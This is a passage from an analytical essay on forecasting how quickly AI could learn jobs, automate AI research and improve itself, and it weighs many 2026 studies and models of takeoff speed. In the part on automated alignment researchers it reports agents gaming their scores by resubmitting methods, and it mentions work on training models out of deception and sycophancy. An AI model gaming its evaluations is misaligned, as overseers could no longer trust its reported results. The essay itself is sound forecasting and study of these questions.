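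These obstacles vary so much between jobs that a single date for "AI can learn any job" leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to know. A better forecast would consider, for each occupation, whether the data exists, whether an AI company can obtain it, and how long feedback takes.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides an index that forecasters can use as a rough start. An AI model scored 17,951 tasks on how easily developers could build software in which AI could practise them. The criteria included whether someone can check the result, simulate the setting and give frequent feedback. Computer and mathematical occupations scored highest, averaging 56 out of 100, and construction scored 8. Two other AI models produced very similar rankings, although all three could make the same mistakes. The index covers present training methods and gives zero to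 any task that needs a body. It also leaves out whether firms would share their data, so forecasters have to account for that themselves.

The question about feedback matters most for a fast learner. A simple formula for the time it needs is

$$T = n\left(\frac{w}{s}+d\right)$$

where n is the number of successive rounds of trying something and correcting it, w is how long one attempt takes a person, s is how many times faster the AI works, and d is the wait for the result. Working faster shrinks only the first term in the brackets. Running more copies can reduce n, because they can try several ideas at once, but it can't reduce d.

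Suppose a skill takes 200 rounds, each with an hour of work and a minute's wait. A person needs about 203 hours, and an AI that works 100 times faster needs just over five hours. Suppose another skill takes three rounds, each with a month of work and a ten-year wait. The person and the AI both need a little over 30 years.

| | Software testing | Prostate surgery | Long-term corporate strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
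| Does the data exist? | Yes, in large amounts | Partly | Very little |
| Can an AI company obtain it? | Often | With hospitals' and patients' agreement | Rarely |
| How long does feedback take? | Usually seconds to weeks | Minutes to five years | Often years or decades |

#### Software testing

A software tester looks for faults before customers find them. Public projects contain millions of programs, along with bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs. A learner can also create its own practice by planting faults in a working program and running its tests, and it finds out almost immediately whether the tests caught them.

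The learner can't find out this way which faults matter to a particular firm's customers. A payroll program may pass every test and still confuse the clerks who use it. The learner has to wait for the release and the complaints, which usually takes weeks. The firm already receives the complaints, so the learner needs only its permission to get them. If AI reaches the milestone, forecasters should expect this to be one of the first jobs where it overtakes people.

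#### Surgery

Surgeons get some feedback at once, such as bleeding, and some much later. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy* cites figures for surgery to remove a cancerous prostate. Five years after surgery, blood tests showed signs of returning cancer in 17.9% of patients whose surgeons had done only 10 of these operations, compared with 10.7% of patients whose surgeons had done more than 250. Results improved little after about 250 operations. *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* reports that the most experienced surgeons cured nearly all patients whose cancer was confined to the prostate. Its researchers infer that recurrence in these patients depends mainly on technique.

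To test whether a new technique improves outcomes as much as the drop from 17.9% to 10.7%, an AI surgeon would need about 370 patients for each technique, by the usual statistical standards. A thousand robots could do all 740 operations in a day, but the results would take another five years.

People don't wait that long to learn, and an AI wouldn't have to either. Soon after the operation, a laboratory can report whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue. They did in 36% of patients whose surgeons had done fewer than 50 operations, and in 11% of patients whose surgeons had done over 1,000. But this result is only loosely related to whether the cancer returns. A learner that pursued it alone could improve its score by cutting more widely, and damage nerves the patient needs. Reed's title refers to this danger.

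Old records help more. If a hospital filmed its operations and followed the patients for five years, an AI can learn from the results today. But these records cover only techniques that surgeons already use, so they are more useful for matching experienced surgeons than for surpassing them.

Simulation has helped less so far. According to *SurgVIL* (2026), collecting enough data remains a central bottleneck for surgical robots, and robots trained in simulation have trouble with real equipment. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), researchers trained a robot on 849 demonstrations in live animals. It successfully removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits while sharing control with a person. Practising first on tissue outside the body didn't change any of its decisions in the live animals. Four rabbits are too few to settle much, but we would expect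 this result if the useful data came only from living patients.

#### Long-term corporate strategy

Executives score 34 in Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, the lowest of any seniority level, compared with 43 for mid-level staff. The researchers say this is because people disagree about what counts as success for a chief executive and because the setting is hard to simulate.

Suppose a decision to build a factory abroad takes ten years to prove right or wrong. A chief executive may see only two or three such decisions through in a career. The minutes and forecasts behind them are usually secret, and no record shows what would have happened without the factory. A thousand copies of the learner could advise a thousand firms at once, but the results would still take ten years to arrive, and they would all come from the same decade, with the same wars and interest rates. Reed also mentions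 that work may change in response to AI, which would make lessons from before AI less valuable.

AI could still match human executives fairly soon. Executives learned their trade under the same conditions, mostly from colleagues, histories and their own few attempts, so an equally efficient learner with the same material could become about as good. AI might become much better than them by reasoning more carefully about existing evidence, but nobody could confirm the improvement from results for many years. Transformer reports that both sides of the dispute mostly accept delays of this kind; in its example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A forecast that AI will be running companies better than the best executives a year after the milestone therefore can't be based on how quickly it learns from experience, because most of the relevant experience won't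 have happened yet.

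## How to judge whether automated AI research comes before efficient learning

Forethought's plan for teaching AI the economy's jobs depends on an efficient learning algorithm that nobody has yet, and which it expects automated AI researchers to invent. Patel called this implausible in 2025 and expected AI companies to achieve efficient learning gradually by themselves. The order matters to a forecaster because it determines whether the learning-efficiency milestone would come early enough to be a warning.

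In the learning-first order, people discover efficient learning. Superintelligence then follows from pooled learning, from the new learner taking over AI research, or from both. In the research-first order, AI systems automate AI research while they still need enormous amounts of data, and then discover efficient learning themselves.

### What each order implies for the milestone as a warning

If efficient learning comes before automated AI research, the milestone is a good warning sign. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026 and rivals to copy it soon after. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Tests such as Epoch AI's board game would then show the milestone approaching long before anyone had pooled the experience of a million copies of a model.

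If automated research comes first, the milestone may come too late to serve as a warning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 debate with Patel, Greenblatt estimates that fully automated AI research would produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year. The public might also not see the system at first. Patel says Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos in February 2026, but the public did not get it until about June. At Greenblatt's pace, a four-month delay would hide roughly a year and a half's worth of ordinary progress. A forecaster who expects this order should watch how much research AI can do without people, and treat the milestone as a sign of what will soon happen to other jobs.

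The order also affects how to revise forecasts. Greenblatt's median date is about 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research, and about 2033 for AI that beats people at every job, including unfamiliar ones it has to learn. Yet if he saw AI fully automate its own research, he would expect the second milestone within about a year. These estimates are consistent because a minority of scenarios with very long gaps can push back the later median. On this view, anything that delays automated research also delays efficient learning. When AI does badly at research, someone who expects people to discover efficient learning has less reason to change their forecast.

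### Patel's objection and the replies

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a plan that Patel heard from people who expect very rapid progress within five years. AI companies would use many prepared practice tasks to build a superhuman AI researcher. A million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after Ilya Sutskever, would then work out how to learn from experience. Patel compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He thinks it very unlikely that a researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

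Patel also argues that an AI doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides to do Sutskever's job, so companies that train models to make them must expect those models to keep learning poorly on the job. This is weak evidence, because a company may want the income from office work in the meantime. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel himself describes the companies' plan as training models on common office tasks and leaving the less predictable ones until automated researchers have solved sample efficiency.

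By then Patel considered the question open. He criticised both people who dismiss automated research and people who "just assume that God pops out the other end". After the debate he wrote that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a large speed-up was plausible. The December objection is therefore not Patel's settled view, but it still needs an answer.

The objection is too strong as a general rule. Evolution can't learn as a child does, but it tried variations and kept what worked, and this produced the human ability to learn. Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that a system with very wasteful training can help solve a problem that people had failed to solve for over 160 years. The objection is also weaker if AI can do more than repeat what it has seen. Developers built a system with today's abilities from simpler material, without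 examples of such a system to train on.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Research requires learning on the job, because a researcher has to draw the right lesson from each failed experiment. A poor learner would need more experiments to reach the same conclusion, and running more copies of it would help only to a point because they would all share the company's chips. How serious this is depends on how much time and compute AI needs to test an idea.

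### Whether AI can check its own research

Greenblatt thinks AI research suits present training methods unusually well because so much of it can be scored. A company can give a model eight chips and ask it to train a small language model to a fixed standard faster than before. It can set similar tasks that involve training image classifiers or video generators, and use the scores for reinforcement learning. In some ways he considers this easier than mathematics, where it may be impossible to tell whether a half-finished proof will succeed. A researcher trying to halve a model's training time can see when she is halfway there, and separate improvements usually add up.

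The company would then run larger experiments, such as briefly training a big model further, and a few at full size. If an AI's idea proved useful in real research, the company could turn that episode into another practice task.

Patel replied that AI had settled specific mathematical questions but had not created a new field such as group theory. He suspects that AI research sometimes needs ideas of that kind, and gives scaling laws such as Chinchilla as an example. Someone had to think of asking how loss depends on model size and data, and the answer became useful only later, in expensive models. Greenblatt considers machine learning a shallow field by comparison, where even scaling laws can be explained quickly. He thinks AI mainly lacks practical intuition about which experiments to run and how to set them up. Patel wondered whether the easy ideas would run out by 2030, and Greenblatt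 accepted that they might.

When Patel asked which part of AI research was hardest to check, Greenblatt named large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. Companies can partly avoid the problem by training smaller models more often, and he thinks they already do.

Progress on efficient learning is easy to measure at small scale. In the debate, Patel suggested asking an AI to train a model, by any method, that improves as it replays the same video game. Q Labs' contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens would also work. But small tests can mislead. Training on cellular automata, for instance, helped only when text was very scarce. An automated researcher could collect hundreds of ideas that help in small tests and need expensive training runs to find the few that still help at larger scale. Greenblatt's argument is therefore more convincing for improvements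 to known methods than for a new kind of learner whose advantages appear only in large models.

### What automated researchers have achieved

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026. That figure is weak evidence about research, and Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate productivity. A more useful measure is Anthropic's test of how much each new model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

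Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

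*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader comparison. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For seven of the ten, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied ideas, each spending up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

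Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The contest is still good evidence that an inexpensive search with a reliable score can beat expert judgement without one. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score, so even a reliable score needs safeguards against cheating.

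#### Learning from experiments

A fairer contest, in which people could also learn from their results, came in October with *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems. Competitors chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI assistant wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The main measure was the amount of computing the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed.

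For Claude Opus 5.5 the ratio was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A typical run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The ratio is the most direct evidence against the narrower version of Patel's objection, because a model whose training was very wasteful got more out of limited experiments than the best human competitors did.

The ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months. The models' speed in reaching a good result is therefore growing much faster than their ability to improve on it. The problems also came with a quick and accurate score, while real research often lacks a good measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and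 the experts never had to work without the score.

None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can't invent, because forty hours on one chip may favour tuning and combining existing techniques.

### Whether AI can choose what to study

Anthropic thinks people's main remaining advantage is judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust. The AI evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas (cited in Kanke, 2026, *rTaste*).

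To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, AI would make the better choice more than half the time only if people went wrong at over two-thirds of such moments.

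Choosing between whole projects is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that people agree on 77%, using another researcher's score for each proposal. The two scores in a pair often came from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

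The test included only pairs where researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Models therefore did badly on choices that experts found fairly clear. But the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project would succeed.

Kanke's study avoids part of that problem by carrying out the proposals. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments, and AI auditors judged the results. They considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% opened a new direction. The models' favourite experiments were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first.

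*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human research communities later published, and found that AI was better at identifying a community's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. If that is right, AI would need more from people than a promising direction.

Anthropic argues that AI's weak judgement might not matter much, because breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. A few people could choose directions while AI did the rest. This is a good argument that AI will speed up research, but efficient learning may be one of the rare breakthroughs. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An AI could do that with known methods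 and still produce a successor that needs as much data as it did.

### Matching human researchers while learning badly

Forethought's case that automated research comes first starts from AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when its AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. People still contribute at that point, and because their strengths differ from the AIs', Forethought guesses that the two together might make ten times as much progress as people alone. Research would therefore speed up sharply around then.

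AIs can reach parity without matching people in every respect, because they can make up for weak learning with numbers, speed and knowledge. Forethought expects that AIs will still need far more data than a person to learn a new skill at that point, since this is one of their main weaknesses now. It is less confident of this if parity is a decade away, because a new kind of AI might have different weaknesses.

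The expectation that automated AI research will come first is more convincing for efficient training than for efficient learning on the job. GPT-6 Astra has already beaten the human baseline for moves in ARC Prize's games, while companies still rely on people to direct research. AI could therefore learn efficiently on the job in some digital tasks before it takes over much of the research, and train efficiently only afterward.

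### The cost of learning what AI invents

Inefficient learning would become more of a handicap once automated research succeeded. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it or with it. If AI invented a replacement, it would have no such material to learn from. It might match human researchers on the techniques it inherited but fall behind them on the ones it invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

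Adding a write-up of a new technique to the next model's training data would not be enough for the model to learn it, since a poor learner needs to see an idea used in many contexts. AI could generate thousands of examples, but this would take computing, and training on machine-made text alone often works less well than training on a mixture that includes human writing. A company could also ignore techniques that cost too much to teach, but it would lose their benefits. Human researchers can learn a method from one good paper, so they might become more valuable just when AI started to invent things.

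Chen and colleagues' study gives slight evidence of this dependence. In one test, their agents closed 29.4% of the gap to perfect behaviour with a prepared survey of earlier research and 20.7% without it, but these figures come from single runs, so the difference is only suggestive. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that builds on a published technique.

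#### Whether the cost would stop acceleration

Forethought argues that AI's difficulty in mastering new techniques would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. It gives two reasons, which apply to different situations. One is that companies will improve AI's learning methods until it can master a new technique without a large amount of human writing, and the difficulty will disappear. The other is that the difficulty will slow each step by about the same proportion, so if each step would have been faster than the last, it still will be.

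The proportion is the weak point. In this example with made-up numbers, each advance would take half as long as the one before if there were no extra cost:

| Advance | No extra cost | 50% longer each time | 3 months longer each time | Cost multiplier doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 18 months |
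| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 5 | 0.8 months | 1.1 months | 3.8 months | 18 months |

Forethought's claim holds if every advance takes 50% longer. A fixed delay of three months has almost the same effect over the first four advances, but it prevents any later advance from taking less than three months. Such a delay could occur if teaching each technique required a long training run on the same chips. If the slowdown factor doubles with each advance, it cancels the acceleration completely.

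The multiplier is unlikely to keep doubling, because human writing has no more value to lose once it is useless. It could still rise for a while as AI replaces inherited techniques one by one, and that period matters most to a forecast of the next few years. Forethought's conclusion is therefore plausible in the long run but less certain for the early stages.

Forethought predicts a similar slowdown when AI surpasses the experts who now provide its best examples. AI would then have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for longer. Forethought hasn't measured the combined effect, but would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the time a software intelligence explosion takes.

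Researchers could already measure part of the cost of inefficient learning. They could give a model a paper on a technique invented after its training, ask it to use the technique in new experiments, and compare it with human researchers who had read only the same paper. They could then repeat the test after giving the model a thousand machine-written examples as well. If the model did as well as people with the paper alone, the cost would be small, and on-the-job learning efficiency would already be close to human level in the field that matters most for automated research. If it needed the examples, forecasters could use the price of generating them as a first estimate of the cost.

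## How to estimate the speed of recursive self-improvement

Human researchers already have human-level learning efficiency, and their work has not set off runaway progress. A machine that learned equally well might set it off, because a company can copy software, speed it up and replace it with a better version. For that to happen, the machine would have to become good at AI research and be cheap enough to run in large numbers. Extra research labour would have to keep producing progress while the supply of chips stayed roughly fixed. Each improvement would also have to add enough labour to find the next one, which is usually harder to find.

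The statistician I. J. Good overlooked this last condition in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. AI research could then slow down even after AI does all of it.

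### The standard model

Economists compare the two forces with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much an AI company gets out of a given amount of computing, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research, and research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. To double efficiency, the AIs have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But there is also twice as much labour to do it. Dividing the work by the labour gives

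$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{1/r-1}$$

If r is 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last but has twice the labour, so it takes about 0.89 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, each doubling requires 3.17 times as much research, so it takes about 1.59 times as long and progress slows. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

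The difference builds up quickly, as this example with a first doubling of six months shows:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.3 months | 9.5 months |
| 3rd | 4.8 months | 15 months |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 38 months |
| 10th | 2.1 months | 32 years |
| All ten | About 3 years | About 86 years |

### Recent estimates of r

The central estimates are mostly near or above 1, but they are very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of these fields, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

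Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that AI progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else held it back. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. However, the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it makes progress less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If r stayed the same but doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed of progress, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

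In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research AI does per unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough, because a fixed number of chips must otherwise cover more and more tasks as capability grows, and the tasks that only humans can do will limit progress if it doesn't.

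Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. Even if the central estimate for efficiency is right, the acceleration would be gentle at first. In the simple model, an r of 1.07 makes each doubling take about 96% as long as the last.

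The speed of past efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations than all other factors combined. A simpler calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows why. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, so r equals 1. They also cite an estimate of tenfold yearly efficiency gains across all of AI development, which would raise r to 2.1, and another of 1.5-fold gains in the pre-training of small models, which would lower it to 0.37.

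Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to sustain acceleration. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that, to sustain acceleration, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, though the gain seems to be rising. The 9% depends partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so the comparison is only rough evidence that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

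### How a shortage of computing could lower r

All these estimates rely on data from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without much more hardware, and some software advances, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, according to Chan and colleagues.

Forethought suggests that software progress might have been only half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, so an estimate of 1.2 would become 0.6 and the forecast would move from the middle to the right-hand column of the table. Forethought, which generally expects acceleration, says this could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion.

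The halving is a guess, but it has some support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from using a few such advances at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms.

Experiments need chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Under a standard economic assumption, doubling the researchers but not the chips would then multiply research output by the cube root of two, an increase of only 26%. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 reflect growth in both labour and computing, dividing them by three gives 0.4 to 0.6.

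That assumption may be wrong, because better researchers might learn more from fewer or smaller experiments and so make up for much of the missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. Their baseline estimate suggested that they can do so easily enough for an explosion. But according to Chan and colleagues, the same data imply that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and his co-researchers, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

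In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert doubted that companies short of chips would let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of them. Companies have since become more willing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But chips that run AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so a larger AI workforce may make the shortage worse.

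### Why the length of each round matters

In the standard model, software efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time when r is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.89 times as long, infinitely many doublings fit into about 55 months. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because of physical limits. Still, the result affects how people picture the years before those limits.

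In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In the equations, every tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. A real company has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before that system can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the system's current level, so that better systems make much larger improvements. A system that starts at level 1 reaches 2 after six months, 6 after a year, 42 after eighteen months, 1,806 after two years and 3,263,442 after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is finite on every date. If the system instead improved continuously, at a rate per six months equal to the square of its current level, its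 level would become infinite after six months.

#### When infinite growth is still possible

Growth can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds of self-improvement shorten quickly enough. If they last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so only a finite number can happen by any date. If each lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period. AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used this halving pattern in 1985. If AIs did the research that doubles computer speed, and ran on those computers, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, with speed becoming infinite after four years.

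Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. Frontier training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. But a company can train a finished model further without starting again, and an agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds. However, Ord expects the gains from changing only the harness to run out quickly.

Progress could still be extremely fast even if rounds had a minimum length. If no round in Solomonoff's example could take less than a month, speed would increase 32-fold in just under four years, then double every month, a 4,096-fold increase each year. This would be ordinary exponential growth, but a government would find it no easier to keep up with.

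#### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord's analysis therefore still allows growth to be faster than exponential. This can happen with a fixed generation time if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. It can also happen for a while if the rounds get shorter, even if the percentage gain stays the same. Ord finds the second path quite plausible. On that path, AI progress would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a much higher exponential rate when the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the possible improvements ran out.

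*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress can amplify itself, and increasing difficulty can later end the acceleration. The paper adds that if companies share improvements, the whole industry can accelerate even when no single company could alone. A forecaster who examines only the leading company could miss this.

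These results also make it harder to recognise an explosion from early data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued the total would never become infinite. Ord argues that a measured return above 1 is evidence of an explosion but can't confirm one, because the return may change later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than r.

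### Where learning efficiency enters

The standard model has no separate term for how much data a system needs. More efficient learning could speed up self-improvement by letting AI do more of the research, getting more from each experiment, or shortening training. Each of these would affect the forecast differently.

In Tadepalli's model, a better learner would mainly increase the share of research tasks that AI can do, because it could do work with little training data. The central estimates suggest that capability is already improving fast enough, so this might not make much difference. But Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. Ord points out that an AI could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack continual learning or sample efficiency. If real research needs those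 abilities more than METR's tasks do, capability may be a tighter limit than the estimates suggest, and a better learner would matter more.

An AI that learned as much from one experiment as it once did from ten could reach ten times as many conclusions with the same hardware, which would relieve the shortage of chips. A fixed tenfold gain would make every doubling take a tenth as long, but it would not change the ratio between the length of one doubling and the next. Better learning would raise r only if it kept improving along with the rest of the software, or if it made later discoveries easier relative to earlier ones.

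Training time could change the most. Suppose a new method needed a thousandth of the data and the same computing per token. A three-month training run would then take about two hours on the same chips, which would remove one of the main limits on generation time. If the method also needed a thousand times more computing per token, the run would still take three months. Some known ways to save data even make training longer. By the earlier estimate from the corrected Chinchilla law, a model 20 times larger needs about a quarter of the data but five times the computing, so a three-month run would take 15 months.

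The speed of recursive self-improvement also depends on how much computing the learner needs to run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. If AIs with expert ability needed no more computing than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. If they needed a thousand times more for the same work, it could run only 20,000. This is still more than the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ, but OpenAI would also need its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

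### Whether a brain-like algorithm would make takeoff sudden

Byrnes expects better learning methods to need far less computing than present ones. He guesses that a brain-like algorithm could think at human level and speed on a single gaming GPU, and could even learn from scratch on one. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, rather than on how little data it needs.

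If Byrnes is right, the main thing missing for AGI is an algorithm. Powerful enough chips are already common, so whoever found the algorithm could soon run an enormous number of copies of the AI. There might be little time between the first impressive version and superintelligence, which is why he expects a sudden takeoff.

Such a learner could also start a new job without the special data collection that present models need. Byrnes notes that this collection can be slow, expensive or impossible. One reply is that people would also benefit from such preparation if they could learn a job once and share the skill with every copy of themselves.

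The main argument against Byrnes is that known methods mostly save data by using more computing. Some who make this argument think that training a human-level learner would take at least a thousand times more computing than the best gaming chip could provide. The tradeoff in known methods is reasonable evidence about improvements to those methods, but weaker evidence about an algorithm nobody has found. The brain shows that an efficient learner can exist, though not that one could run on a chip with little computing.

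Greenblatt's estimate that the brain does 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime helps compare the two positions. A gaming chip that does about 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 95 years to match that total. A thousand such chips would need about five weeks, if the work could be divided among them and the learner didn't have to wait for real experience. So Byrnes could be wrong about the single chip and still be right that a small company could train the system. If the algorithm needed a thousand times more computing than the brain, finishing in five weeks would take a million chips, and only the largest developers could do it.

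#### One large jump or a loop

A sudden takeoff of this kind could happen without recursive self-improvement. One discovery could produce a large jump, and pooled learning could then spread skills among the copies. The jump might also start a self-sustaining loop, depending on how hard the next discoveries were.

Suppose r is 0.6 and a better learner suddenly makes all AI research ten times faster. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 0.6 months instead of six. The next four take about 1, 1.5, 2.4 and 3.8 months, so efficiency rises 32-fold in just over nine months, compared with nearly eight years without the jump. But the sixth doubling takes six months again, and later ones take longer. If r were 1.2, the doublings would keep getting shorter until hardware or generation time limited them.

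A jump can also fade because it improves only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If two necessary steps each use half of a company's computing, reducing one to almost no computing only halves the total. Further progress then depends entirely on the other step.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a Forethought study, gives about a 60% chance that software advances will compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten. Forethought doesn't expect progress averaged over a year to be 30 times faster "absent a major paradigm shift". A brain-like learner would probably count as such a shift, so those odds are weak evidence about Byrnes's scenario. Past estimates of r are weak evidence too, because they measure how quickly researchers found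 improvements to existing methods. A new kind of learner might have many easy improvements left to find, or it might already be close to the best the hardware allows.

After such a jump, a forecaster could exclude gains from new chips and time the next several doublings of software efficiency. If each doubling took longer than the last, the jump would probably be fading. If the doublings kept getting faster, the forecaster would also need to know how long each round of development took and how much of that time the company could still cut.

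## How to compare forecasts that rest on different definitions

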